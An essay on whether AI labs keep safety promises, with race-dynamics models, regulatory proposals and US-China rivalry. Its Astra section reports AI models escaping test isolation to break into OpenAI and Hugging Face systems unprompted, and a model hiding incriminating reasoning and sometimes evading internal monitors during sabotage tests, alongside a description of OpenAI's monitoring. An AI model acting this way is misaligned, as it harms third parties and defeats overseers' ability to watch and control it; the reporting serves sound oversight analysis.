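OpenAI's clearest failure to keep a safety promise was over computing power. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI far smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. In May 2024 both leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported that month that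 the team never received its 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests. The four years had not run out, but OpenAI had dissolved the team that was supposed to receive the compute.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it neared AGI. OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing staff from criticising the company, and anyone who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After *Vox* published the terms in May, Altman said he had not known about the threat to people's shares and that OpenAI had never carried it out. The company then released former employees from the restriction.

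OpenAI had never made a public promise about exit agreements, but silencing staff makes every other promise harder to check, because outsiders mostly learn from staff whether a lab is following its own policy. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked labs to stop banning criticism about risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who go public when other channels fail. Anthropic now promises that its agreements won't stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly, and it accepts anonymous reports, though these go to its own executives and directors.

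Google and xAI have each released a model to the public weeks before publishing a safety report on it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google disputed this, and the commitments set no deadline for reports on individual models. xAI did miss a deadline it had set for itself. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and promised a final version within three months, but it did not deliver that version until August. It also released Grok 4 in July without a safety report, which it published in August.

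*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman et al., 2025) scored sixteen companies on a detailed rubric based on the eight White House promises. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. The researchers counted only what companies had disclosed, so a lab with excellent security that said nothing about it would also score zero. The low scores are therefore better evidence of secrecy than of broken promises.

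*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still reach only 52%. Campos had criticised the policies in 2023, and the criteria reflect his view that a lab should state how much risk it will accept, so a lab that thinks nobody can yet estimate that risk will score badly. Even so, OpenAI led the first ranking but scored no more than 35% in this one mainly because the White House had asked for much less than these criteria require.

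### OpenAI slows down Astra

The best example of a lab slowing down under its own framework began with a security failure at OpenAI. In the summer of 2026, the company was testing models' hacking ability with some safeguards turned down. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated the model's abilities.

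OpenAI then found that Astra, a different model that had played no part in the break-in, might be its first to reach Critical in cybersecurity. A model does so if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. Events moved quickly:

- After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
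- On August 7, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating. It paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements.
- On August 18 it disclosed that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold and that it would revise the Preparedness Framework.
- On August 28 it restarted the large run. It confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 and released the model, as GPT-6 Astra, on September 3.

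The new monitoring used a lot of compute for a company short of chips. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used roughly 20% as much compute as running the monitored models, which is less than 20% of the company's total compute.

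OpenAI's safeguards on Astra burdened customers too. OpenAI initially limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

OpenAI held back valuable training although no rule required its rivals to wait. Anthropic did not have to do this in May 2025, because its safeguards were ready in time. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier lab had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also reports evidence of improvement. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of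 runs, while Astra never tried to.

There are good reasons to discount this case, though. The two-week pause followed the break-in, and any company whose software had just attacked another firm would have had legal and commercial reasons to stop and fix its security. OpenAI told reporters that the measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The suspected Critical rating probably did contribute to the measures, since OpenAI tightened its controls again on August 7. But we can't tell how much OpenAI would have slowed down without the break-in, or how long it delayed Astra, because it had not announced a release date.

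OpenAI also decided for itself that the safeguards were good enough. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at keeping incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI found Astra less likely to misbehave overall and was candid about the weakness, but it released the model while one of its main protections was becoming less reliable.

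Whether OpenAI followed its own halt rule depends on whether the stricter controls it announced on August 7 count as specifying a Critical standard. It stopped the work that didn't meet those controls and let the rest continue. But it had expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, and it began the rewrite only after it suspected that one had. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still used the 2025 thresholds. On September 28, a month after the large run restarted, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives early guidelines for the safety evidence it wants before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company wrote that it was still working on a framework to codify them.

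## What can one lab's restraint achieve without rules that bind its rivals?

Labs can race even if all of them fear a disaster. A lab that speeds up keeps the whole benefit of arriving earlier, but if its haste causes a catastrophe, its rivals and everybody else bear most of the loss. Anthropic cited this kind of collective action problem as its reason for dropping its pause commitment. OpenAI slowed Astra even though no rival had to wait.

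Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman described an early model of such a race in *Racing to the precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. A team's speed depends on its skill and on how much care it chooses to take, because care slows it down. The fastest team wins, and its AI is more likely to be safe if it took more care. Teams take less care when they badly want to stop a rival from winning. They also take less care when skill matters little, because taking less care is then more likely to decide the race.

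### Gan's model of three racing labs

The economist Li Gan has since put numbers on the problem. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three identical labs going through a dangerous "takeoff period". It starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The model works like this:

1. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research. Safety research always gets 5%, and customers get the rest.
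2. Each lab's compute doubles every six months, and better models make research faster.
3. Using powerful models is dangerous, and so is training stronger ones. A year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64%.
4. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If they avoid one, each lab keeps a business, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth half the industry's total value. A lab that arrives a year before two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with a third if all three arrive together.

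Suppose a lab is deciding whether to take one more month. Gan calculates how much that month must reduce the total danger before the lab will accept it. (The unit is cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when the probability is small.) For a racing lab the figure is:

3 × 0.25% + 2 × 7.5% × 0.5 = 8.25%

The 0.25% is the cost of waiting a month for income. Gan multiplies it by three because each lab counts only its own third of the loss. The second part is the fear of losing the prize to two rivals: a month's head start raises a lab's odds against each by about 7.5%, and the prize is half the industry's value. Under a common rule, all three labs wait together and none loses its place, so a month's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the danger by 0.25%, while a racing lab needs a reduction 33 times as large.

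Slowing down also takes a much bigger cut in research than one might expect. If x is the percentage of compute that goes to capability research and T is the length of the takeoff in months, Gan's formula for arrival time comes to:

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

At 50% the takeoff lasts 18 months. If a lab halves its share to 25%, the square root is 1.41 and the last bracket is 1.83, so the right side comes to 3.59 and T is 22.1 months. Halving the research share therefore delays arrival by only about four months, partly because the lab reaches each later stage with more compute than it would have had.

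Gan finds that a takeoff would last 69 months under a common rule. For a takeoff to last that long, the same formula implies that labs could spend only 0.06% of their compute on capability research, which is very close to a pause. The takeoff ends at all only because compute keeps doubling for almost six years, by which time 0.06% of it is more than a lab's entire starting supply. It is hard to believe that investors would keep paying for that growth while capabilities barely moved.

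| What the labs do | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab slows down alone | 0.06%; rivals 35% | About 20 months for the rivals | 57% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

When one lab almost stops, its rivals have one fewer competitor for the prize, so they slow down a little and, by the formula, arrive about two months later. The risk falls by 18 percentage points, which is 27% of what the common rule achieves. That would be a very large benefit if the numbers were real, but most of it comes from removing one of three equally dangerous labs. If the lab that stops is the most careful one, the benefit is probably smaller. Because the labs in the model are identical, it can't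 show whether a careful lab at the frontier improves the others, as Amodei claims.

The 75% is an assumption that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%, though those figures are for AI in general, not for a takeoff at full speed. Gan also set the strength of the contest to make racing labs choose to spend 50% on research, so the model doesn't predict that they will.

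When Gan starts from 25% instead, a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%, and a racing lab needs about 7 times the benefit that the common rule needs, rather than 33 times. The labs still go too fast, but there is much less to gain from slowing them. These results depend on safety research making progress during the delay. If the labs learned nothing from it, delay would only prolong exposure to dangerous models, and even a common rule wouldn't slow anyone down.

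In Gan's model, the habit of founding new labs because the existing ones seem careless would lead labs to spend more of their compute on capability research. Two labs would spend 11% of it that way, three would spend 50%, and four would spend all they could. If labs published every finding immediately, the race would slow as much as under a common rule, because no lab could get ahead. Gan notes that real open-source releases come late, leave things out, and also help foreign rivals.

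### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text and other data. The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its goals match what its developers intend. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable models.

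Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low, but points out that Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Amodei's claim is compatible with the estimate, because Anthropic could put roughly six weeks at risk commercially while giving everyone else only two or three more days.

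The 14-day wait should do more because it would apply to each new generation of models. Lifland estimates that if the wait lasted throughout takeoff, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and moved its chips to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside would expose such a public pretence. That offers some protection, but only if staff know enough to recognise the pretence and feel free to report it.

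Roger Dearnaley, another commenter there, defends Anthropic's refusal to stop completely. He argues that if AI goes well 80% of the time when Anthropic builds it quickly and 60% of the time when a rival does, stopping alone is a bad bet, even for someone appalled by a 20% chance of disaster. The arithmetic is sound, but the argument assumes that Anthropic's presence doesn't make its rivals faster or more reckless, which its critics dispute.

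Anthropic has said that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider public deliberation that is missing, according to the writer Stephen Downes's commentary on Amodei's September essay.

The delay may matter more as an example. Amodei presents it as a first step towards rules he wants for everyone. A lab that has tried a waiting period can tell legislators what it lost by waiting, and its rivals will find it harder to call the idea unworkable. Lifland, who wants much more than this, agrees the practice is useful.

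OpenAI quickly matched Anthropic's promise on outside evaluators, and by the end of September six companies had agreed at the White House to independent evaluation. But a lab can accept outside evaluators without falling behind in the race. In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge to limit speed would collapse because each lab would gain by breaking it.

### Who could bind every lab?

In July 2026 more than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodei borrowed the letter's language in September and conceded that some useful forms of coordination between labs are legally difficult and need government support.

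That month, the US government produced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named with the term President Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all of this work. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks, Trump's adviser, credited the companies with "accepting responsibility".

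| | Does it bind the labs? | What it requires | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | Internal checks, outside evaluation, board oversight | None |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Yes | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes | Published frameworks; incident reports within 72 hours | None |
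| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Yes | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | None |
| Amodei's proposal, November 2026 | It would if Congress passed it | Risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside labs, government power to block models | A wait of 60 to 90 days |

Audits could still reduce the risk considerably. If all three labs in Gan's model raised the share of compute they devote to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%, even though they would also put more into capability research. That is slightly lower than the risk if one lab alone almost stopped. If all three also followed a common rule on research, the risk would be 4.1%. But the accord doesn't commit companies to devote any particular amount to safety, or set a penalty for failing an audit.

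Amodei has compared evaluators inside labs to the supervisors who work inside banks, but as Karpf points out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), serious government penalties back up the bank supervisors. The state laws do carry penalties, but New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. That is trivial for companies worth more than a trillion dollars, so publicity and whistleblowers will probably matter more than the fines.

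Amodei's demands have grown. In June 2026 he asked for mandatory testing for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks and for automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By November he also wanted to require a lab with a significantly more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successor without human involvement or understanding.

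Amodei's waiting period is the only measure in the table that would slow the race directly. Lifland estimates that it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. He generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. In practice, labs would argue over what counts as "significantly greater" capability, and a lab could try to stay below that threshold by improving its models in small steps. The AI Futures Project would prefer a cap on the compute labs use for AI research, which is closer to Gan's common rule.

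Either rule would need inspectors, since a lab that cheated in secret would gain on those that complied. Theoretical results differ on how much labs should know about one another. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that teams take more risks when they know their rivals' capabilities. In a 2026 model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, which Gan cites, hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. Inspectors who report to a government rather than to rival labs might avoid both problems.

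### How the labs responded to binding rules

Labs' responses to two California bills give a rough idea of which ones will accept binding rules. SB 1047, introduced in 2024, would have required large developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. It would also have barred them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Musk supported the bill. Anthropic first asked for changes, including less power for the state to act before any harm occurred. After legislators accepted many of them, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

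SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, left out the audits and the ban and focused on disclosure. Anthropic endorsed it shortly before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply through federal or European agreements.

Anthropic has the better record here, though it helped soften the stricter bill and gave its clearest support to the weaker one. OpenAI's preference for federal rules is reasonable in principle, since a single national standard would be simpler, but states still lead on AI regulation more than two years later. Neither bill would have limited the speed of development, so we don't know whether any lab would support a specific bill that did.

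### Antitrust law and the US government

Labs can't simply agree among themselves to slow down, because antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back better products. Established labs could use a safety agreement as cover to save money and protect their lead, leaving customers with worse models. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown.

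Ordinary competition policy, though, assumes that customers benefit when companies move faster, while faster AI development may endanger people who aren't customers. US law already allows some cooperation between competitors. Gan points to Justice Department guidance under which officials weigh the benefits of qualifying joint ventures and technical standards against the harm to competition, and suggests treating limits on research differently from agreements on prices or output. But even the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. A law like Amodei's would avoid most of this problem, because companies that obey the same statute haven't made a private deal.

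The larger obstacle is that the US government wants to win the race. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". It also calls for a review of the Federal Trade Commission's earlier investigations for legal theories that unduly burden AI innovation. When the administration announced the accord, the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

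A White House framework (2026) proposes to override state AI laws without creating a new regulator. The case for overriding them is that a lab can't sensibly train a different model for each state, so the strictest state could end up setting policy for the whole country. Amodei answers that a federal law should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it shouldn't protect a company from being sued for negligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, and would let federal law override state laws only on the specific points it covers. A federal law that overrode state laws without replacing them would remove the only binding US rules in the table. Lotz reports that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift and that calls for restrictions are growing, so the administration's position may not hold.

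### Does rivalry with China justify racing?

The strongest case for racing is that an authoritarian state might build very powerful AI first and use it to entrench its rule at home and gain a military advantage abroad. A US rule wouldn't bind that state's labs. Amodei says US models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which limits what the United States can do alone. Gan's common rule would add more than four years to the takeoff, but the model leaves out foreign competition.

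But the same lead is long enough for a modest slowdown, such as a waiting period that delays a lab by 3.5 to 5 months, though this would use up most of a six-month lead. The United States can also try to lengthen the lead. Amodei wants to keep export controls on advanced chips, and Mowshowitz supports three bills with a similar purpose. Better protection for model weights also helps, because rivals may steal the work of a lab that races ahead with poor security.

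Racing also does nothing to reduce the danger that people lose control of AI, which would be a disaster whoever built it. How much weight to give rivalry with China therefore depends partly on whether one is more afraid of China controlling AI or of nobody controlling it. Either way, the rivalry is a good reason not to stop alone for years, but it hardly justifies rejecting a wait of 60 to 90 days.

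Lifland thinks Amodei underestimates how much time is needed. He thinks getting the risk very low will take many years, far longer than the US lead, so an agreement with China is probably essential. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume research and go as slowly as it could without losing.

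Amodei also wants talks with China, and he welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but he opposes a pause. Lifland's plan depends on China treating the pause as an offer rather than a chance to catch up, and on the United States noticing quickly if China used it to catch up. A hotline won't be enough to detect this, since each side would need a way to check what the other was training.
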